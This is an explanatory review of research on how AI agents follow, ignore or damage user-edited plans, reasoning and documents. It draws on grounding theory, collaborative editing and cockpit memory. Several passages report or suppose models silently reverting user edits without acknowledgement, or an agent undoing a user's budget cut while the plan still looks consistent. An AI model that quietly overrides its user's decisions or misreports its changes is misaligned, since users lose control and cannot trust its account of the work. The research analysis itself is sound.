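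Using a tool also lowered the models' average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, for example from 49 to 28 per cent on statements about tables. Badly written tool calls may explain some of the drop. But accuracy would also fall if the models' own structures often contained mistakes and the models had been getting the right answer by ignoring them.

In the conference plan, a tool that blocked any payment over 15,000 would enforce the edit, as long as the agent gave the tool the new figure and not the old one.

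### Changing the words and changing the activations

Activation patching is a more direct way to find out what a network uses than editing the text and watching the answer. Researchers record the activations from one run of a model and insert them at a chosen point in another run, without changing the text.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared the two methods on puzzles made of invented names. For example, a prompt might state that Mip's teacher is Dolu, Dolu's neighbour is Senk, and Ravo's neighbour is Tib. When asked for the neighbour of Mip's teacher, the model writes "Dolu" as its first step and answers "Senk".

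- To edit the text, the researchers replace "Dolu" with "Ravo" in the model's written step and let it continue. If it follows the edit, it will answer "Tib".
- To patch the activations, they leave "Dolu" on the page but replace the activations at that word. The new ones come from a run in which the prompt made Ravo the teacher. If the model now answers "Tib", it must have used the information held at that position.

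With Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, and patching produced it in 76.9 per cent. Patching at a random position produced it in only about 11 per cent, so the effect depended on the written step. Editing and patching differed by about 20 points on two-step puzzles and 7 points on six-step puzzles.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far a model's written steps carry the information behind its answer. The model may reread an edited step and continue from there, even if it would have reached its original answer by some other route. Part of the gap between text editing and patching may come from the limits of patching, though. Patching the original fact in the prompt should give the highest rate that patching can achieve, but it changed the answer in only 83 per cent of cases, which is still below the rate for text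 editing.

The higher figure matters more to someone who wants to change what a model does, because users edit text, not activations. The patching result matters more to someone who reads a plan or a reasoning outline to learn why the model decided as it did, since a document can control a model well and still explain it poorly. Hippo's users, for example, wanted both to change what the model did and to understand why it did it.

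The 88 per cent figure is also surprisingly high, since in *Breaking the Chain* the same model gave the answer implied by an edited code trace in only 22 per cent of cases. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that each step of the name puzzle starts from the name in the previous step. A model that ignored the edited name would have to repeat the earlier lookups, whereas the code in *Breaking the Chain* was short enough to work through again. If so, edits should work best when the model needs the document to finish the task.

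### Models that reason before they answer

*Breaking the Chain* tested only open models, with the built-in reasoning of the Qwen3 models switched off. Many current models reason at length before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to use an edit but also to find reasons to reject it.

There is good evidence that inserting text into a model's reasoning can steer the model. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) added a sentence at the start of the reasoning, such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." On 500 prompts with requirements that a program could check, this raised the share of fully compliant responses by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. A similar sentence about being a respectful and honest assistant raised some models' refusal rates for unsafe requests by over 40 percentage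 points.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this works because a reasoning model pays more attention to its own reasoning than to the prompt. They examined attention maps, which show how strongly the network draws on each earlier word, and found that the inserted sentences had more influence than similar reminders in the prompt. Sentences inserted later had less effect, perhaps because a model is harder to redirect once it has gone some way in one direction. That might help explain why Magentic-UI's users had mixed success changing plans during the work.

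These results don't necessarily conflict with those on checklists and code. Wu and colleagues' sentences told the model how to behave, and usually repeated something it already had reason to do. An edited code trace makes a claim the model can check and find false. Changing the conference budget is more like giving an instruction, since no outside fact makes 20,000 the correct figure. But the old figure in the chat and the sums in step 5 still contradict the edit.

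Reasoning models often don't follow inserted text that contradicts what they would otherwise conclude. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to support a different option in a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often three models then chose that option.

| Model | Hard science questions | Factual questions |
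|---|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41% | 82% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, the same model after more reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B, also trained by reinforcement learning | 20% | 13% |

Reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards the model for correct final answers, seems to have made the models less likely to accept a conclusion that someone else had inserted. The models usually followed the edited conclusion more closely when they had to answer at once, which, as with the tool, gave them less chance to reconsider. One small model followed a plainly stated new conclusion 77 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but only 23 per cent when it could write an explanation first.

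Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps earlier in the reasoning. When a false step looked like a change of mind ("wait, let me check the options again"), models were more likely to either carry it through to their conclusion or openly reject it than when it looked like ordinary reasoning. Someone who changes 20,000 to 15,000 without comment leaves no such signal. Adding a note such as "reduced from 20,000, so the bookings need to change" may help, though these experiments didn't involve plans.

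A larger test gave similar results. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started 12 open reasoning models off with flawed reasoning on 7,186 problems. An output counted as faithful if the model either continued the inserted reasoning to its conclusion or identified what was wrong with it, and if the insertion made some difference. About half of the outputs failed. The share of faithful outputs was lowest for code (24 per cent) and mathematics (28 per cent) and highest for legal questions (70 per cent). In code and mathematics, models can often find the right answer themselves, and many went back to it without acknowledging the change. In two families of models, adding reinforcement learning to earlier training reduced the faithfulness score by 10 to 14 points.

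Han and colleagues tried two commercial models on the mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.1 only 13 per cent. Commercial providers generally don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning, so the researchers had to present the flawed text as an earlier message from the model and ask it to continue. GPT-5.1 often treated the text as the user's work and pointed out the mistake. The researchers rightly warn against comparing these scores with the others. For an edited plan, GPT-5.1's response might be better, because the edit really is the user's work and the user would probably want to know about a mistake. Both models date from late 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best models a year later.

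Whether a model should follow an edit depends on the kind of edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine open models, using problems that all nine could solve. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer nearly every time, although some insertions more than doubled the length of their reasoning. The researchers count this as robustness, whereas *Breaking the Chain* treats much the same behaviour as a failure to follow the document.

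Both descriptions can be right, since people want a model to resist their typing errors but follow their decisions. The two can look identical in the document. If a user types 1,500 when they mean 15,000, a sensible assistant will query it, but one that questioned every figure would be exhausting to work with. Most of these experiments use false edits, because otherwise it would be unclear whether an answer came from the edit. They therefore probably underestimate how well models follow decisions that the input doesn't contradict.

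### Following a plan over many steps

An agent's plan differs from all these structures because it guides a long series of actions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that ran on four models and made 21,120 attempts to fix reported bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. The researchers removed parts of this plan, added to it, changed its order, or left it out.

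Each attempt's score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: how many of the plan's phases appear, how many are in the right order, and how far the agent kept to those phases without adding others. An agent that finds the code and changes it, but writes no test and checks nothing, completes two of the four phases in order, so its first two fractions are both 0.5. It adds no other phases, so the third is 1. Its score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

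No model followed the plan perfectly. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, while Devstral-small kept to the order but added phases of its own. Agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it, and fewer when a phase was removed, even one they usually skipped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as the context fills up with files and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps made agents depart from it less often and fix more bugs.

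Adding a sensible phase to the plan could also make the results worse when it didn't fit the way the model usually worked. One variation told the agent to run the project's existing tests first, which many programmers would consider good practice. A user who improves a plan by their own standards may therefore get a worse result, at least with these models. But the plans in this study were general instructions that developers set before the work began, not plans that the model wrote and a user then corrected.

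It is also unclear what should count as following a plan. Under the scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), extra actions do not affect the score unless they replace or prevent a planned step. If the agent openly revises the plan, it is scored against the new version. This is reasonable for an agent working alone, which has to adapt when a venue turns out to be fully booked. But if the conference agent openly revised the plan halfway through to put the budget back to 20,000, and kept to that, it could get full marks despite undoing the user's only change. A test of edited plans would have to track the user's changes separately and check whether the agent kept each one to the end.

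## How collaborators keep track of each other's changes

If the user changes the budget from 20,000 to 15,000 and the agent keeps to the old figure, the user may not find out until the receipts arrive. Two people planning a conference at one table would usually notice such a mismatch within seconds, because one would see the other frown at the new figure or reach for the list of bookings. Research on how people do this in conversation and around shared workspaces helps explain what is missing when one of the collaborators is a language model.

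### How people check that they have understood each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) begins with a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. To ask her the question, he had to say the words and also know that she had understood them. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It adds what someone has said to the common ground, and it ends when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip.

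Each contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Until then, the listener could be in any of four states, which apply quite well to an agent and an edited budget:

- State 0: the listener hasn't noticed that the speaker said anything. The edit never reached the agent's context.
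- State 1: the listener noticed something but didn't hear it correctly. The software has reported that the file changed, but the agent hasn't read the new version.
- State 2: the listener heard correctly but didn't understand. The context contains 15,000, and the agent treats it as the budget for the venue and catering only.
- State 3: the listener understood what the speaker meant. The agent treats 15,000 as the limit for everything in step 5.

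The plan on the user's screen says 15,000 in all four states, so the user can't tell them apart by looking at it.

People look for evidence that they have been understood rather than simply assuming it from silence. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of positive evidence: an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn such as an answer to a question, and continued attention. When the exact words matter, people repeat them. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number they were given more than 70 per cent of the time.

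An agent that replies "Budget changed to 15,000" is doing much the same as those customers. The reply shows that it received the figure, but not that it understood what the figure means for the plan, just as a person can repeat a telephone number without knowing whose it is. "The bookings are now 5,000 over. Shall I look for a cheaper venue?" is much better evidence of understanding, because the agent could hardly write it without relating step 2 to step 5. If the agent says nothing and starts work when the user approves the plan, the user sees whether it understood the change only when it makes the booking.

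### What makes checking cheap or costly

People in a conversation try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker who isn't sure of a name may say "a man called Annegra?" and let the other person correct it to "Allegra", which takes less effort than looking up the name first. Whether this saves effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect this, and the table applies them to a plan that a user shares with an agent.

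| Property | Meaning | A plan shared with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same surroundings | No; the agent has only the files and messages that the software supplies |
| Visibility | They can see each other | No; a running list of the agent's actions is the nearest substitute |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Usually no |
| Cotemporality | Each receives a message roughly as the other produces it | In one direction; the user can watch text appear, but the agent gets an edit only on a later run |
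| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Only partly, in editors that let both write at once |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes in the chat; no in the document, where new text may come above old text |
| Reviewability | Each can go back to the other's messages | Yes, but only to earlier versions that the software has kept |
| Revisability | Each can revise a message before the other receives it | Yes for the user, until the next run; for the agent, only if it drafts out of sight |

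Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties, while letters and email have only the last two. A shared plan is therefore closer to email than to conversation. Handing over to the other person takes more work in email, so people try to do more in each turn. Corrections by the other person take a lot of effort, so writers revise before they send. Plan mode fits this pattern, with one long message from the agent followed by one round of editing. This pattern also makes it likely that small doubts will go unraised.

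When two people write to each other, the effort of writing limits how much the other has to read. A model can write a page in seconds that takes the user several minutes to read, so the principle of least effort gives much less reason to expect short messages. But an agent can also reread the whole plan after every edit, which few colleagues would be willing to do.

### How often models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) compared logs of people talking to AI assistants with conversations between people. The assistants rarely asked for clarification and made far fewer follow-up requests than people do. Models could make up for a poor medium by asking more questions.

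A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the messages in this study. On 108 labelled test examples, its average F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false labels, with 1 as a perfect score) was 0.75, and its score for clarifications was 0.67. Its counts, especially of clarifications, are therefore approximate. The researchers also made a benchmark of 1,740 requests. About a quarter need no grounding, so a model can't do well by asking a question every time.

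In an earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), GPT-3.5 took one side of recorded human conversations. In one set of conversations, it asked for clarification about 85 per cent less often than the people had. Across the study, it rarely asked questions or gave acknowledgements at the same points as the people did.

These results describe chat assistants, some of them now very old, and developers can change this behaviour. The agent in the Excel study asked many questions because its designers wanted it to, but it asked them before writing the plan. Asking is just as important after an edit, when the user has changed one thing and said nothing about the rest.

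### What people learn by watching each other work

People working at a table see most changes happen, so they don't have to ask about them. Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, studied groups of two to five people who share a surface such as a whiteboard. They define workspace awareness as the up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with the shared workspace. It includes knowing who is there, what they are doing and where, and how things came to be as they are.

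Collaborators keep track of each other's changes in three ways. They watch each other's bodies, which Gutwin and Greenberg call consequential communication because the information is a by-product of the work. When a captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees it without either of them speaking. Collaborators also notice changes in the objects themselves, which is called feedthrough. An air traffic controller who sees a plane's status change from "approaching" to "landed" can infer what a colleague has just done. Finally, collaborators tell each other what they are doing through speech and gesture.

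An agent that shares an editable plan with a user cannot watch the user's body movements. Feedthrough is also weak, because the current text shows the result of a change but not that anything changed. If the software supplies only the latest version of the plan, the agent cannot tell the user's 15,000 from a figure it wrote itself. The table shows what information the agent would need to be as well informed as a colleague working beside the user.

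| Question | How a colleague would know | What the agent's context would have to include |
|---|---|---|
| Did something change? | They saw the pen move | A notice that step 2 is different from the version the agent last read |
| Who changed it? | They saw whose hand it was | A label showing that the user typed the new figure |
| What was there before? | They remember | The old figure, marked as old |
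| When did it change? | It was just now | A record that the change came after the agent wrote step 5 |
| Why? | They heard a complaint about a sponsor, or they ask | A note from the user, or an answer to a question |

Authorship is particularly useful here because the sums in step 5 are the agent's proposals, while the 15,000 is the user's decision. An agent that knows this has good reason to change the sums and leave the total alone. Without that information, it could also resolve the mismatch by raising the total to 20,000. Software can record most of the items in the table automatically, but only the user can reliably supply the reason.

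Gutwin and Greenberg left knowledge of the future out of their framework because they thought designers probably couldn't support it. Software can record what people have done, but what they will do next has to be inferred. An agent that shares its plan tells the user what it intends to do next, while colleagues at a whiteboard have to guess this about each other. How useful this is depends on how closely the agent follows the plan.

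### How much a shared view is worth

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, measured how much it helps to see a partner's work. Pairs of students sat in separate rooms and talked over an audio link. The Helper could see a finished puzzle and described it to the Worker, who chose four of eight pieces and arranged them on a screen to match.

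In the first experiment, each of 12 pairs solved 24 puzzles. They took an average of 51 seconds per puzzle when the Helper could see the Worker's screen without delay, and 75 seconds when the Helper couldn't see it. With a three-second delay, they took 69 seconds, which was not significantly faster than with no view. Plain-coloured pieces were easier to describe than tartan ones, but this made hardly any difference to the time when the view was immediate.

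In the transcripts, a Worker whose screen was visible to the Helper could just move the right piece, and the Helper would go on to the next instruction. When the Helper couldn't see the screen, one Worker said "I got it", which could have meant that he had understood or that he had found the piece. The Helper kept describing the piece until the Worker said it again.

In the second experiment, with 32 pairs, the Helper saw either the same picture as the Worker or one that had been flipped and rotated. Puzzles took 37 seconds with matching views and 86 seconds with different ones. The Helper could still see whether a piece was in the right place, because the target was rotated in the same way, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. The researchers also compared a continuous view with snapshots that the Worker sent by pressing a button. The continuous view was faster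 (50 seconds against 73), and it helped much more when the views were different.

A user who edits a plan and then presses "approve" sends the agent a snapshot. The times from the experiment won't apply directly to plans, because the puzzles needed a response every few seconds and a plan may need only a few responses an hour. The effect of mismatched views is more likely to apply. If quick feedback matters most when partners see the same material differently, a person working with a language model may need it more than two people working together do.

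### Telling the model what has changed

Comparing two versions of a document shows what changed, but not what the person who changed it intended. *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* (Tang, Abulikemu et al., 2025) presents VIS-ReAct, a system for analysts who sort documents into groups on a screen, highlight passages and add notes. A language model writes a report based on this arrangement. When the analyst changes something, ordinary code lists the differences between the old and new arrangements, which it did more reliably than a model given both versions. One model then infers what the analyst intended and plans a revision, and another makes the revision without rephrasing the rest of the report.

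The researchers tested VIS-ReAct on 35 pairs of arrangements, using GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they also had the model write the whole report again, or revise it from the list of changes without inferring the intention behind them.

| Method | Share of altered paragraphs that needed altering | Share of paragraphs needing alteration that were altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Write the report again | 75% | 100% |
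| Revise from the list of changes | 98% | 65% |
| Infer the intention, then revise | 95% | 83% |

Rewriting the report changed every paragraph, including those that should have stayed the same. Working from only a list of changes led to careful edits but missed about a third of the paragraphs that needed them. In the conference plan, this would be like noticing the new total but not updating step 5. Adding a first step of inferring the intention behind the changes recovered about half of the missed paragraphs, with little downside.

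The test of VIS-ReAct used a fixed rule to decide which paragraphs needed altering, rather than the judgement of an analyst who had made the changes for a reason. The researchers say they don't know whether the inferred intentions match people's actual intentions. The system does show the user the inferred intention next to the edits, which gives them better evidence than a bare acknowledgement and something specific to correct. However, a revision took about 20 seconds for ten documents, and after many rounds the report was messier than one written in a single pass.

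### Four times at which a person can make a change

What an agent needs to be told about a change also depends on when the user makes it.

The simplest time for a user to edit a plan is before the work starts, as in plan mode. The agent is waiting and hasn't acted on the plan, so only the plan can be out of date. The main weakness of editing then is that the user may get no evidence that the agent understood the changes until the work begins. The agent could first state what it now thinks the plan requires, though this gives the user more to read.

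A user can also make changes between steps, after seeing some results, as in Cocoa and the Excel prototype. But the change may conflict with work the agent has already done. If the user cuts the budget after the agent has paid 9,000 for the venue, the agent can no longer revise that amount. The plan has to separate money spent from money planned, or the agent may try to reduce a bill it has already paid.

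Edits made during generation are harder to handle because they don't affect a run already under way. The software has to stop the model, add the edit to its context and start it again. Hippo's pauses and Magentic-UI's interruptions work at this point in the loop. There is a good case for interrupting early, since Clark and Brennan note that mistakes in conversation tend to snowball and that people correct themselves as soon as they notice one. But the software also has to handle the half-finished text. If it keeps text the model wrote while the old budget was in its context, the model may continue in the same direction.

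The user and the agent can both change the document at the same time. Neither has to wait, but the software has to combine two sets of edits, each made without knowledge of the other.

### Merged text can still contradict itself

An instruction such as "insert this at character 212" can point to the wrong place when two parties edit at once, because text that one of them adds near the top moves everything below it. Many shared editors solve this with a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. In a typical version for text, every character has a permanent identifier, made from the name of the copy where someone typed it and a counter. An insertion then means "put this after character 57 from the agent's copy", which remains correct however much text is added above it. When someone deletes a character, the software hides it but keeps its identifier, so other edits can still refer to it.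 If two insertions belong in the same place, a fixed rule decides which comes first. All copies that have received the same edits therefore have the same text, even if the edits arrived in different orders.

Suppose the conference plan is in an editor like this. The user changes the budget in step 2 from 20,000 to 15,000. At the same moment, the agent finds that the venue costs more than expected. It raises that figure to 10,000 and cuts the catering to 6,000, so that step 5 still adds up to the old total. The merged plan reads:

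> 2\. Set the total budget at 15,000.
>
> 5\. Book the venue (10,000), the catering (6,000) and the speakers' travel (4,000).

The merge is technically correct, since it kept both edits and the two copies are identical. The agent's edit was sensible when the agent made it. But the plan is 5,000 over budget, and the software doesn't give a warning because the edits didn't overlap.

Overlapping edits can be easier to spot. If the user replaces the total with 15,000 while the agent replaces it with 18,000, the merge deletes the old digits and keeps both new numbers. Step 2 then gives the budget as "15,00018,000", which is clearly not a figure anyone chose. "Conflict-free" means only that every copy has the same characters, so the merged text can still be wrong.

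### An agent that responds to edits as they happen

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool in which a person and an agent can change the same draft at any time. CoWriter merges their edits with Yjs, a widely used CRDT, and also gives the agent some of the awareness that merging can't provide. A component called the Monitor uses a language model to examine each of the user's edits and decide whether the agent should respond. A flag shows the agent when the user has changed the draft since the agent last read it. The software also reminds the agent of questions that either side has left unanswered, and both the user and the agent can consult a log of the goal, the main decisions and recent events.

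If the user renames something in one place, the agent is supposed to update the other mentions without being asked, which is what step 5 of the conference plan needs. But the design may still miss changes. Edits that arrive while the agent is busy go into a queue, and perhaps only the last one triggers a response. If the user cuts the budget and then corrects a spelling mistake, the agent may respond only to the spelling correction. The new budget will be in the document when the agent next reads it, but the agent may not be prompted to deal with its consequences. The agent also edits in whole blocks, such as paragraphs. If it replaces a paragraph in which the user has just changed one figure, the merge could remove the user's change.

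Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with CoWriter and one with a plainer version that had the same editor and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven would rather use CoWriter again, and one preferred the plainer version. The students were also more willing to publish their CoWriter posts under their own names. The CoWriter agent asked a question, offered a choice or proposed a next step 0.57 times per 100 words it wrote, compared with 0.24 for the plainer version. Users responded directly to 57 per cent of these invitations with CoWriter and 47 per cent with the plainer version.

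The CoWriter agent sent more messages per session than the plainer version (25 against 16), but it wrote 27 per cent fewer words and made smaller changes to the draft. Clark and Brennan similarly describe people giving an address over the telephone in short pieces and waiting for the other person to confirm each one. The study by Amar and colleagues supports working in small pieces with plenty of questions, but not necessarily simultaneous editing, since both versions had the same editor. They measured engagement and writing quality, so we don't know how often the agent dealt correctly with an edit it hadn't been told about in the chat.

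### Keeping the agent out of the text

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) describes an editor in which people can write at the same time, with Yjs syncing their changes, but agents can only add comments. A person has to accept an agent's suggestion before it enters the text. The researchers chose this partly because co-authors may take a change to their words as criticism. Everyone on a team can see all the agents, the tasks assigned to them and a log of what each agent did and why.

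Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week, mostly for their own writing projects. Agents started 376 of the 468 comments, but only 16 of the 152 suggestions that people accepted came from those comments. The other 136 were replies to comments that a person had started. A reply appears where someone is already working and answers something they have just asked, so they don't have to work out what it is about. Comments that agents scattered over the document had neither advantage, and participants complained that there were too many and that they were too long. This is to be expected when agents can write comments with almost no effort but the team has to spend time reading them.

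People also accepted suggestions made in reply to their own comments after about two minutes on average, but took about an hour when the reply was to a teammate's comment. (A few very long delays raised the second average.) Teammates treated suggestions more as tasks to handle later than as part of a conversation.

Most participants preferred to start the agents themselves, and only seven of the 67 tasks they created had an automatic trigger. One participant hated the idea of an agent "doing stuff when I was not there", and another didn't discover the results of an automatic task until later. But one person set an agent to summarise the document whenever everyone had gone offline, and found the recap useful on returning. People may object less to an agent working in their absence if its job is to tell them what has happened. The study had no comparison group and recruited mainly students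 and university staff, so it is better evidence of how teams might use such agents than of how well the agents work.

A recap like this can also cover a document's whole history. Ink & Switch, a research lab, built a timeline that combines edits with a chat-like list of notes. A language model writes a short summary of each set of changes, and users can mark milestones and add comments, for example to explain a change. The researchers used the timeline on their own documents for several weeks and found the summaries more successful than any other way they had tried of showing changes to writing.

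The researchers were evaluating their own tool and had not yet tested it with edits made by AI agents. Such edits would make the history more useful, but they would also make mistakes in the summaries more serious. "Reduced the budget and updated the bookings" would be a fair summary of the merged conference plan, but it would make the plan sound consistent. A reader would have to open the exact changes to see that the bookings still add up to 20,000.

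## How errors accumulate as a document passes back and forth

The merged conference plan went wrong in a single exchange. In a longer project, a plan may pass back and forth dozens of times, and both sides come to rely on it as a record of decisions they made weeks earlier. They can rely on it only if each edit preserves everything that nobody meant to change.

### How a cockpit remembers a landing speed

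As networked computers were replacing work at a single machine, *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) proposed studying people and their tools as one thinking system, as a new foundation for HCI. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) is a clear example. Hutchins, who had observed airline crews on more than 100 flights, asked how a cockpit, meaning the pilots together with their instruments and papers, remembers landing speeds. Much of what this system stores is in plain view, so an observer can follow it without guessing what is in the pilots' heads.

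An airliner's wing works best at high speed. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew has to extend panels called flaps and slats, which change the wing's shape. If the aircraft flies too slowly for the current shape, the wing can stall, which is very dangerous near the ground. The safe speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to find them for every landing. In a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a landing speed of 128 knots passes through these steps:

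1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds. This pilot opens a booklet of printed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds, which gives the landing speed as 128.
2. The same pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot who is flying repeats them.
3. Each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial. One marker goes at 128.
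4. During the final checklist, each pilot compares their markers with the other pilot's and with the card, and confirms aloud that they match.
5. At 500 feet, the pilot who isn't flying calls out how far the aircraft is from its target speed. If the target is 128, "plus four" means 132. From then on, this pilot calls out the speed whenever it is more than five knots off.

By the end, neither pilot needs to recall the number 128, because they only have to see whether the needle is close to a marker. Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they let the crew look instead of remember and don't improve anyone's memory.

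The speed is now on the card and on two dials, and both pilots have heard it, so a mistake in one copy shows up as a disagreement with another. If one pilot mishears 128 as 138, the other can notice when the first repeats the number. If one pilot puts a marker in the wrong place, the two dials won't match. If the crew opens the booklet at the wrong card, the weight printed on the card will differ from the weight on the display a few inches above it.

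Checks like these compare copies, so they can miss a mistake made before the copying. In March 2003, an airliner's tail struck the runway during take-off from Auckland. According to Defense Daily's *Transcription Mistake Led to Tailstrike Accident*, someone had entered a 2 instead of a 3 on the card used for setting the markers. *How a cockpit calculates its speeds* (Henriqson, van Winsen and colleagues, 2011) likewise describes the calculation of take-off speeds as vulnerable to potentially disastrous mistakes. If two pilots set their dials from the same wrong card, the dials will match and comparing them won't reveal the error. Comparing the card with the weight display is a better check because the display gets its figure from the aircraft, not the card.

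Hutchins took the procedures from an airline's manual and calls his account "somewhat stylized." He explains how the checks can catch errors but doesn't measure how often they do. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his analysis and that of Henriqson and colleagues fall short of describing the cockpit as a system.

### What a plan would need to serve as a joint memory

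The cockpit's memory depends on each transfer preserving the value and on each pilot being able to check that it did. The materials help with both. Using the printed card doesn't alter it, and sliding one marker to 128 leaves the one at 227 where it was. The earlier copy is still there after each transfer, so the pilots can compare the two.

An editable plan may meet neither condition. An agent that updates a plan by rewriting the whole document has to reproduce every figure, and the new version replaces the old one on the screen. If the agent changes the venue's figure from 9,000 to 9,500 while adding a speaker to the conference plan, nothing on the page shows that the new figure is wrong.

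The theory therefore predicts that a document can serve as joint memory only if rewriting preserves the content no one meant to change or makes any damage visible. Hutchins didn't need to worry much about rewriting, because pilots copy a few numbers at a time and have no reason to rewrite the card.

### Edits that should cancel out

It is hard to measure whether a model has damaged a document, because the document is supposed to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, solve this problem with pairs of instructions that undo each other. In one pair, the model must split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end with the accounts it started with. The model does each step in a separate session, so it can't look back at the original while it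 merges the files.

This benchmark, called DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. It has 310 real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, each with 5 to 10 pairs of instructions. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need. In the main experiment, 19 models each made ten round trips with every document, or 20 edits, and each trip started from the result of the last. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is the version after *k* edits, the score is:

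RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

Here "sim" is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program to calculate it for each kind of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't affect it. Because of the weights, a score of 75 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the lines are wrong.

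The table's last column shows where each model would have finished if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20, at the first trip's rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
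| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | less than 1 |

The three best models lost about 25 per cent on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50 per cent. Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of work if it keeps at least 98 per cent after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models met this threshold with Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

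A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify more than 12,000 editing steps. The models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94 per cent of the steps, and only part of it in about one in six. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Why the loss slows down

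Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8 per cent after one round trip. At that rate, it would have kept about 72 per cent (0.968¹⁰) after ten. It kept 80.9 per cent, an average loss of 2.1 per cent per trip instead of 3.2. All the models in the table kept more after ten trips than their first trip would suggest.

One reason the damage slows is that most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the models had to repeat some tasks, and a repeated task tends to do less new damage. Laban and colleagues tested this on one document from each of 50 fields. GPT-5.4 kept 87 per cent when it repeated a single task ten times, but only 67 per cent when it rotated through different tasks. Everyday work is more varied than the benchmark, so the slowdown may be smaller there.

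Another likely reason is that the average combines documents that degrade at very different rates. Suppose a quarter of the documents lost 12.8 per cent of what remained on every trip and the rest lost nothing. The average would be 96.8 per cent after one trip and about 81 per cent after ten, almost exactly Gemini's result. The decline would slow because the fragile documents would have less left to lose on each trip. The real pattern is surely messier, but most of the damage did occur in a minority of the round trips.

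The loss slows but doesn't stop. In a longer experiment with four GPT models, the best, GPT-5.4, had fallen below 60 per cent after 100 edits and was still losing content.

### What uneven damage means for spot checks

Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for at least 80 per cent of each model's total loss. Between critical failures, the models often reproduced a document almost perfectly. The stronger models made about as many small errors as the weaker ones, but their critical failures were rarer and came later.

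Trusting a model because its first few edits were fine is risky. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5 per cent of the documents had a critical failure on the first round trip, and 38 per cent had at least one by the tenth. So about a third of the documents that got through the first trip without a critical failure had one later, and checking only the first result would have missed these failures.

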